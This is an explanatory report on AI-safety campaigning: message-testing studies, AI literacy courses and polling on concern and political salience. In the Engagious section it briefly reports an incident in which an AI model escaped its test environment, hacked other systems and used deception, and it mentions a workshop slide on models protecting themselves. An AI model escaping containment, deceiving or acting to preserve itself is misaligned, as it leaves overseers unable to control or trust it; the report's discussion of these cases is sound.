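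Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, while respondents more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest score overall. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the worst theme across all demographic groups, but in their own breakdown it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

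With only three messages per theme, one poor message can lower the average considerably. This happened with mental health, where one message described a person who said their AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero. Better-written extinction messages might also have scored higher.

A more basic limitation is that a ranking does not measure how a message affects the people who hear it. Each MaxDiff question adds one "most" and one "least", so the average score across all 18 messages is always zero, whether all of them would get people to protest or all of them are useless. A negative score means only that people preferred the other messages on the screen.

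An experiment would instead show each message to a separate, randomly chosen group and compare each group's actions with those of a group that saw no message. Suppose 10% of the group with no message sign a petition, and 12% sign after reading about either jobs or extinction. The two messages are equally effective at getting signatures, even if nearly everyone who compares them prefers the one about jobs. A ranking can also miss a small, receptive minority. An extinction message that has no effect on 95% of people but turns the other 5% into committed volunteers would rank low in MaxDiff but be very useful to PauseAI. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say that people already working on AI safety are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger.

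People are also poor judges of what will move them. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial of advertisements shown to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. In the trial, however, urgent instructions paired with pictures of climate damage produced the strongest response. The trial measured engagement with advertisements, which takes far less commitment than joining a protest, but it shows that campaigns can choose the wrong messages if they rely on the preferences people report in surveys.

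Similarly, participants in Seismic's own focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected this with politics. Many saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Messages about jobs, the top-ranked theme, may therefore lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to testing the effect of messages. In March 2026 it published a pre-registered trial in which 3,467 British adults each read about a randomly chosen AI harm and then said how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

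The index gives 100 to the harm that did most to make people willing to act and scores the others relative to it. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the index can't show how large the differences were. If an index compares gains over a control group, gains of 2 and 0.28 points on a willingness scale would produce scores of 100 and 14. So would gains of 0.2 and 0.028 points, which are too small for any campaign to notice.

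More than a quarter of participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a statement of willingness, because signing takes some effort and other people may see the name. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, whichever harm they had read about, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction were less likely to sign than the others. It also doesn't show how many people would have signed without reading anything.

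Small differences between the groups would also be hard to detect. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, Social Change Lab planned experiments with eight conditions. If the trial kept to that number, each group had about 430 people. With a signing rate of around 25%, two groups of that size would have to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The first way the project might fail, according to the proposal, is that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise people outside it.

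Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab had already called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement. But the link is a correlation, and politically active people may both get angry more easily and sign more petitions, in which case making other people angry would achieve little.

*Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* describes a test of 17 interventions with 31,324 American adults. Climate advocacy increased most when an intervention stirred both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. An AI safety campaign that only makes people angry may therefore move fewer of them to act than one that also stirs positive emotions, although nobody has run an equally large test on AI.

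### What people actually do

The most thorough evidence on action comes from an experiment on issues other than AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to 14,779 British adults for about seven minutes each. The chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the welfare of pigs, without revealing that aim. In the control group, they discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

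The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). Participants also gave more money to the organisations. In both studies, the researchers used a range of models and instructions, so they could test whether the approaches that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures.

Chatbot messages that did more to change people's opinions did not reliably get more people to act. In the first study, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction. In the second study, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Chatbots told to give information about the issue in the first study raised support by 0.20 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.07 for those given other instructions, but the two produced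 about the same number of extra signatures. In the second study, giving information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people make a specific plan for when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot choose from all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. A correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant with eight strategies, and about 0.51 with 15 combinations, so a moderate link could have been missed. All the strategies were also fairly effective at getting people to sign, so there was little variation to explain. And the correlations compare methods of persuasion rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

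Another result helps explain the gap. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who had. An opponent who becomes neutral still won't sign, while a supporter may sign simply because someone asked. Choosing a message by how much it changes minds can therefore be a mistake. If most of the audience already agrees, a plain request with clear instructions may be more effective than a better argument. The video that showed viewers how to email their representatives in 17 seconds took this approach.

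Seismic had independently begun looking for people who were likely to act. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world. It then picked out five groups that combined some concern about AI with a habit of civic action. One group, which it calls World Guardians, is fairly affluent and somewhat older. Its members sign petitions and vote often, and it is the group most likely to think there is too little AI regulation. This may be a better use of survey data than ranking messages, because past action is some guide to future action even when people cannot predict what will persuade them.

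None of the petitions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues concerned AI safety, though one opposed facial recognition. The researchers also paid people to take part in a conversation that a campaign would struggle to get them to start, and signing a petition takes much less effort than marching or volunteering. The experiments still undermine the common practice, on both sides of the dispute about AI messages, of inferring how people will act from their attitudes. Johanna's finding that fear raises concern doesn't show that fear would produce signatures, nor does a low survey score for extinction show that messages about extinction would fail to produce them.

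### Why extinction messages might be weak

Trippenbach and colleagues use three ideas from psychology to explain why extinction messages perform poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to things they can relate to themselves. They admit that these ideas come from research in other fields and that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI, but existing studies allow a rough check.

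According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own mortality dismiss the reminder and cling to what they already believe. If that were the main obstacle, extinction messages should not make people more worried, but Hoes and Gilardi and Johanna found that they did. However, their participants had agreed to read what they were given, whereas someone at home can scroll past a frightening headline. Avoidance could still reduce the number of people who pay attention.

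The theory also doesn't easily explain messages that succeeded. When focus groups talked about children and AI, they kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers, which are also reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a film that moved public opinion. They explain that many viewers at the time remembered the Second World War. Those memories may be why the film did not seem abstract, but they don't explain why viewers were willing to watch so much death.

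**Underestimating exponential growth.** Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Someone who assumes it gains the same amount every month as in the first expects it to grow 13-fold. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who make this mistake will find scenarios of runaway AI progress unrealistic. This could plausibly explain disbelief, but AI would presumably also have to progress rapidly before it could take a large share of jobs, and jobs came first in their ranking. Researchers could test the idea by teaching half of a group about doubling before showing everyone the same extinction message.

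The explanation that fits the evidence best is that people respond to messages they can relate to themselves. Most people have a job, a child or a memory of being a lonely teenager, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after conversations with a chatbot. However, messages about mental health did badly even though the subject is very personal. They did worse than messages about weapons of mass destruction, and people without children ranked the children theme second.

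A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI could cause extinction. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms. Johanna found that readers thought the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect. A campaign can do little about fear of death except change the subject, but it can answer disbelief with evidence.

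Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in which participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show which lines they liked. In July 2026 the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence of the danger of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the later warnings about catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

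The comparison is imperfect because the August groups were different people. The firm had also changed other parts of the script and begun to admit openly that the danger sounds like science fiction. The participants had no personal connection with Hugging Face, so if the incident made the difference, it did so by making the danger more believable rather than more personal.

### Extinction or everyday harms as the opening message

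Campaigners disagree about what follows if everyday harms do move people more effectively. Miller, of PauseAI's British group, sees them as a way to lead people towards concern about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also suggests that concerns such as job loss and surveillance may be the way to get existential risk into legislation, but it describes a long-standing worry among people in AI safety that these concerns could displace existential risk altogether.

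In the gateway that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide creates "policy demand", and lawmakers respond with rules that require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm. These rules then apply to dangerous models as well as to harmful companion chatbots. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda. They acknowledge that lawmakers might stop at parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without creating any wider ability to regulate AI.

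A more serious objection is that people may mobilise in large numbers for something other than AI safety. Environmental harms came first in the Social Change Lab trial, and British campaigners have already used that subject in real petitions. Pownall, in *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, asks the government to examine the effects of data centres on wildlife, water, energy and local communities. The petition passed 10,000 signatures within three days of its publication in October 2026 and later reached 28,882. Foxglove, in *Ban new data centres that harm communities or climate*, demands clean power, no wasted water and a say for local people before anyone builds. Even if a government granted everything in Foxglove's petition, a developer could train the same model on clean power. A halt to construction would do more, by limiting the computing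 power available in Britain, but a company could build in another country.

Messages about children fit the intended policy more closely, because testing a model before release can catch both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and one that helps someone make a weapon. But lawmakers could still settle for an age limit, the kind of half-measure that ControlAI fears.

How much this objection matters depends on the policy. In Engagious' groups, people supported all six proposed measures, including government testing for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for such rules apparently lose little by beginning with jobs or children. None of the six was a ban on superintelligence, however, and the limited evidence suggests that this approach loses more when the measure is stronger. In Johanna's experiment,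 the frightening article increased support most for a pause, the most demanding policy for developers.

Engagious recommends starting with present harms, moving to a real incident and then to catastrophe, and ending with specific regulations. It did not test the reverse order, and it measured people's reactions to a script, not what they did afterwards. A better test would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs, children, data centres or an unrelated subject, then show everyone the same two petitions, one for testing models before release and one for a ban on superintelligence. If readers of the data-centre text were no more likely to sign either petition than readers of the unrelated text, their anger about data centres would not help a campaign for safer models.

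## Courses, workshops and AI literacy

A course is meant to build understanding and skill, while a campaign is meant to get people to adopt a view or act on a request. A course can succeed in teaching how a chatbot produces its answers, for example, even if its students go on to disagree about pausing AI development. The goal of such teaching is usually called AI literacy, which means knowing roughly how AI works, using it sensibly, checking its output and thinking about its effects on other people.

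### Online courses, workshops and official programmes

Elements of AI is probably the best-known mass course. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018, hoping to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finns. It is free and online, and requires no programming. It covers search, probability, machine learning and neural networks, and ends with social effects such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. More than a million people have signed up, though that figure includes people who did not finish.

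Workshops reach far fewer people at a time but leave room for discussion. The AI Safety Awareness Project starts its session by explaining how AI learns from examples instead of following written rules, and covers benefits such as tumour detection before turning to risks. Several times, participants commit to their own estimate of the chance of a future event before they see the average forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website. Forecasters there gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 30% chance that unemployment among recent American graduates would exceed 20% before 2030.

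The workshop also leans towards campaigning. Its slides quote many people who are alarmed and hardly any who think the danger is exaggerated. One slide gives researchers' average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI as 14.4%. That is almost three times the median of 5% mentioned earlier, because a minority of very high answers pulled up the average. The question also covered a permanent loss of human power, as well as extinction. Learning why the average and median differ so much would help participants judge similar figures. Another slide lists laboratory experiments under a heading about models protecting themselves "in real life".

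Governments have begun to write AI literacy into school programmes. In May 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission published a draft framework for primary and secondary schools. It listed 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The OECD also plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in its international PISA assessment in 2029.

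European law makes companies responsible for training adults in AI literacy. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required those that provide AI systems, or use them in their work, to ensure as far as they could that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission then proposed to drop this duty and have itself and national governments encourage training instead. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in March 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

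The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened companies' duty on AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

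National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Because the article sets no required level of literacy, they can more easily check that a company offered training than that anyone learned from it. A company might comply by offering a short class on writing better prompts. The duty covers only staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf, so customers benefit indirectly at most. The Parliament had wanted governments to support literacy in the wider population too, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final Article 4 asks governments only to help companies with their training.

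### The deficit model

All these programmes assume that people who know more will judge better. Scholars of science communication have for decades criticised a version of this assumption called the "deficit model". According to this model, people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge, so experts should build trust by informing them. ControlAI reasons similarly when it says the public fails to worry about extinction mainly out of ignorance, although it hopes that knowledge will lead to more worry instead of more trust.

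Knowledge of science is only weakly related to attitudes towards it. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found a correlation of about 0.08 between knowing scientific facts and having a favourable attitude to science. This means that less than 1% of the variation in attitudes is associated with knowledge.

Critics also object that the model treats ignorance as a problem only among the public. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, the British government restricted sheep sales in Cumbria and at first expected the contamination to pass within weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that government scientists had relied on research into clay soils, whereas radioactive caesium stayed available to plants in the acid, peaty soils of the hills. The farmers knew their land and animals, but the scientists made little use of that knowledge. The farmers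 had good reasons to lose trust in the scientists, and lessons in radiation physics would not have restored it. Similarly, a nurse or benefits adviser may know how a chatbot's answer will go wrong in practice even if its developer doesn't.

The criticism is strongest against programmes that want their students to end up with a particular attitude, and weaker against those that teach a skill. Someone who cannot recognise a false answer does lack a skill that a lesson might teach.

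### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In four polls, however, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who understand AI would be keener to use it. All 36 senior executives they asked at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

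In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its text unchanged). Ratings were about 0.05 points lower for each extra correct answer, so a student with 21 correct answers would be expected to give ratings about 0.4 points lower than one with 13. The published statistics imply a modest link, with literacy accounting for about 5% of the differences between students. In two larger studies of about 1,000 adults each, it accounted for about 10% and 0.5%.

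Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program could write a love poem may feel awe and want to try it, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. In their last study, this link held for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but for other tasks the more knowledgeable people preferred AI more. In another study, people who knew more also thought AI was more capable and were less afraid of its effect on humanity. General AI education is therefore not a reliable way for campaigners to raise alarm.

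In one of the seven studies, the link between lower AI literacy and greater use seems to depend on the kind of tool. The study asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool and averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, analysed the tools separately. For image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps, a one-standard-deviation rise in literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having used a tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, which could easily be chance. Adding the original study's controls made the link for writing assistants stronger and, on some measures, statistically significant. The reanalysis doesn't affect the study of students, which asked about a chatbot directly but measured intentions, not use.

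The kind of knowledge may matter too. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people with a better understanding of AI ethics found proposed uses of AI less acceptable. But all these results come from comparing people who already differed, not from teaching anyone, so they can't show what a course would change. Reluctance also isn't the same as good judgement, because someone who refuses to use AI for anything fails to separate its good uses from its bad ones, as does someone who trusts it with everything.

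### Trials of short lessons

Trials that do teach people have had more encouraging results, at least over a few minutes. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested lessons on judging social media posts and reported the results in *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026). In March 2025, 6,000 adults representative of the British population each judged ten true and five false posts and stated how confident they were. Confidence raised the score for a correct answer and lowered it for a mistake. Some participants first took a quiz that gave instant feedback and tips for spotting false content, and some of these saw a reminder of the lessons halfway through. Others saw labels on the false posts, with or without the quiz. A control group got no help.

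The most effective combination was the quiz, the reminder and a label from fact-checkers, which raised scores on false posts by 18.55% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 16.49% to 20.61%). If the control group had averaged 50 out of 100, for example, this group would have averaged about 59. The increase overstates the effect of teaching, because the label told people that fact-checkers had flagged the post as fake.

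The groups that got only one kind of help provide better evidence for teaching. The quiz, with or without the reminder, improved scores substantially more than labels did, even though it gave no hint about any particular post. Scores on true posts did not change significantly, so participants had not simply learned to distrust everything. However, they judged the posts straight after the quiz. Ofcom did not test them again later, and it warns that the effect of such lessons may fade.

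In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that reading Facebook's tips for spotting false news made Americans 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and that a gain was still measurable several weeks later. Among highly educated Indians, the initial gain was 17.5% but did not last, and in a rural part of northern India the tips had no effect. A lesson that works in one country may therefore need redesigning for another.

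Both trials concerned news. Chatbots pose a different problem because the user's question shapes the answer. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a short workshop for middle-school pupils, who then used a chatbot to solve science problems. Compared with a control group, the pupils who took the workshop accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. Their final scores were only modestly better, and both groups still scored low.

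A more direct approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. Earlier attempts had done little to stop people relying on models too much, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigates why. If a model's errors are scattered across many small categories, nobody can remember them all. The usual test, which counts correct final answers, can also miss lessons that worked. For example, a user might learn that a chatbot is bad at a certain kind of tax question and rightly ignore its answer, but then make her own mistake. The paper therefore also measures how well people predict when the model will fail, a skill that people looking for faults in models also need. It concludes that this kind of teaching could still reduce overreliance.

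### Whether training makes public input more useful

No published study has tested whether an AI literacy course makes ordinary people's ratings or fault reports more useful to a chatbot's developer. The nearest evidence comes from data annotators, a laboratory game and teachers who built their own chatbots.

Annotators label or write examples for training AI. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators marked attempts at persuasion and manipulation in texts. Over time they agreed with each other more, and models trained on their labels performed better, but mainly those who were already experts seemed to become more competent. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) found that in-house annotators could learn to write complex, high-quality conversations with only slides, instant messaging and weekly meetings, which a course with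 a million students cannot offer.

The experiment closest to the ratings that developers collect comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants in a simple game saw pairs of short paths that a vehicle could take across a grid and said which they preferred. Each move took away a point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. An algorithm then had to work out the value of moves, coins and the goal from the preferences alone. This requires an assumption about how people choose, such as by adding up the points on each path or by judging how good the decisions were.

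The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the goal is six moves away. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, scoring −1. Path B goes three moves towards the goal, scoring −3. Someone who adds up points prefers A. But B can still lead to a final total of 44 (50 − 6), while A can reach only 40 (50 − 12 + 2), so someone who judges the decisions prefers B.

The researchers randomly assigned people to learn to judge decisions, to learn to add up points, or to learn neither method, with ten people in each group. Both lessons changed people's preferences in the intended direction. The algorithm learned values that produced near-perfect play more often from people taught to judge decisions than from the control group, but its results were comparatively poor with people taught to add up points. Training can therefore make feedback more consistent without making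 it more useful. In a follow-up with a different game, only the simpler method, adding up points, transferred. The experiment is only a rough guide to chatbot ratings, which usually concern a single answer, because the difference between the methods largely disappears in that case.

Trained amateurs have so far been disappointing at finding faults in AI. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 university educators on an online course that taught them to write prompts and evaluate AI output. The educators built 214 chatbots, of which 36 reached real users. An AI model sorted more than 17,000 messages by type, and a researcher checked a sample. The educators had tried 91% of the ordinary kinds of use that later occurred with each chatbot. For misuse, such as attempts to get homework answers or bypass the rules, they had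 tried only 6 of the 23 kinds (26%).

The gap mattered because the educators trusted rules they had not tried to break. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot wrongly gave a user the full answer, the chatbot had written instructions not to. More testing did not help by itself, as the amount of testing had almost no correlation with the failure rate across the 36 chatbots (0.05). Teachers tend to imagine a cooperative student, and repeating the same friendly conversation will not reveal what a student looking for a shortcut can do.

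Xiao and colleagues recommend that each trainee test at least one example of every kind of misuse found in earlier users' conversations. This is more specific than the usual advice to test broadly, but they have not yet tried it. The study also can't show whether the course helped the educators find more faults, because they took no test beforehand. The next group will build a chatbot at the start as well, which will provide a baseline but can't replace a control group.

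## Whether campaigns have changed opinion and policy

For a campaign to change the law, people must hear of a risk, become concerned about it, rank it above other problems and put pressure on politicians, who must then change policy. Any of these steps can fail. By late 2026 a majority of Americans were worried about AI, but few ranked it among their top issues, and the broadest opposition was to data centres rather than to dangerous models.

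### Awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has tracked awareness in the United States that AI could cause human extinction since December 2022. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. The share rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

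The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. It surveyed 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. With a sample of that size, chance could move the figure by about five points either way, and people paid to answer online surveys may hear more about AI than others do. The upward trend is more reliable. If all four surveys had 300 respondents, chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 15% to 24%.

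The question also measures more than awareness. As one reader pointed out to the Observatory, someone may know the warnings about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. The share of Americans who have heard the warnings is therefore probably above 24%.

### Concern

Small changes in wording can shift a poll result by tens of points, so only repeated questions with the same wording can show a trend. Our World in Data notes in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* that such questions are scarce. The longest series in the table below comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and appears in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The others come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), YouGov (2025), the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and, for Britain, King's College London's *Over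 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026).

| Answer | Earlier results | Latest result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI will have negative effects on society | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025) | 47% (June 2025) | YouGov |
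| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI has more risks than benefits (Britain) | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) | King's College London |

Pew's figure jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular and the first open letters appeared, and has stayed near 50% since. Campaign spending grew a great deal after 2023 with no visible effect on the figure. That doesn't prove the campaigns failed, since concern might have fallen without them as people got used to AI. Gallup's figure did fall between 2023 and 2025 before rising again, so a campaigner can report a sharp rise since 2025 and a critic can report no change since 2023.

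Pew's average has held steady, but some age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, so worry about finding work may explain their growing concern better than any campaign does.

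Polls that repeated the same question indicate that concern about the worst outcomes of AI did not collapse, and that it rose in the first half of 2025. Accounts of how concern about losing control of AI has changed disagree. In one, it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%. None of the repeated questions shows a fall nearly that steep. The apparent fall could come from comparing an earlier poll that used milder wording with a YouGov poll from late 2024, in which 36% were concerned about the end of the human race. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reports that 36%, and YouGov's figure later rose. The 60% is also weak evidence of a trend, because Trippenbach and colleagues took it from several polls instead of one repeated question.

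Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest recent figure. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The 30-point difference from YouGov's 43% doesn't measure a rise in concern, because it is much easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Even so, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, 53%, had barely changed since March.

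### Salience

Concern about AI has not made it a leading political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, which is the combination a campaign about extinction risk needs.

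Other polls give very different figures for AI's importance to voters, mainly because their questions differ. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an October poll in which 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. People could choose many issues, so they could name AI without leaving out another. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July which single issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, AI was not among the answers given by at least 4%. The 6% is probably the best guide to AI's political weight, because voters and politicians eventually have to choose between issues.

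Senior congressional staff had a similar impression. In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of respondents expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the November elections, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

How much voters care about AI can change quickly, however. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. In a possible sign of the same pattern, voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

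### Why low salience weakens public opinion

Large majorities favour stronger rules. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, thought development was too fast. Research on American government gives several reasons why such majorities may not be enough to change policy.

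The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy between 1981 and 2002. They compared each outcome with the views of average citizens, well-off citizens and organised interest groups. After they accounted for the other two groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect. The government adopted about 30% of proposals whether few or many average citizens supported them. It adopted about 18% of proposals when one in five well-off citizens supported them, and about 45% when four in five did.

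Critics of the study replied that average and well-off citizens agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and that each side won about half the time when they disagreed. Average citizens may therefore often get what they want, even if their opinions aren't the reason. Safety standards have 86% support, so the well-off are unlikely to be the main opponents, and organised interests are the more likely obstacle.

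Gilens and Page's averages cover both obscure and prominent issues. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the American states in 2012 and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often when an issue was prominent. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that prominence matters for AI policy too. They say that elites and institutions decide while the public pays little attention, and that an industry that cares intensely can defeat a mildly interested majority.

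The industry has a lot of money for this purpose. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than 15 times the maximum budget of FLI's Protect What's Human advertising. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

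Trippenbach and colleagues see the cryptocurrency industry as the model. In 2024 its main committee, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticized the industry, and he lost. He may well have lost without that spending, since he lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump won by eleven. But other politicians can become careful about opposing an industry without proof that it can end careers.

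### Pressure from marches and from data centres

In February 2026 campaigners held what was then Britain's largest protest against AI, marching past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts attendance at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people, and a march the following November drew about 1,000. The movement is growing quickly but is still small enough that a member of Parliament could overlook it.

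Many of the marchers were worried about data centres and water. Global Action Plan, one of the groups supporting the march, coordinated several demonstrations against data centres elsewhere in Britain that weekend. In the United States, opposition to data centres has become a serious election issue. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their community, and that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

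*How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, by Desjardins and Anderson, describes opposition that unites voters across party lines and candidates racing to respond with policy. Brown, who ran for the Senate again in 2026, used an advertisement calling his opponent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers", according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

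Data centres are much easier to campaign against than models. Residents can see them and may expect them to make noise, use local water or raise electricity bills. They usually need permission from local officials, who live nearby and may face re-election. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. No march against superintelligence has had a comparable effect, although blocking a data centre does not make any model safer.

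### What lawmakers have promised

ControlAI's best results come from briefing lawmakers directly. According to Miotti and colleagues, 110 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign statement by spring 2026, fewer than a tenth of the members of the two Houses. Supporters accept that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. They do not call for the international prohibition that is ControlAI's goal, or commit to voting for any particular bill.

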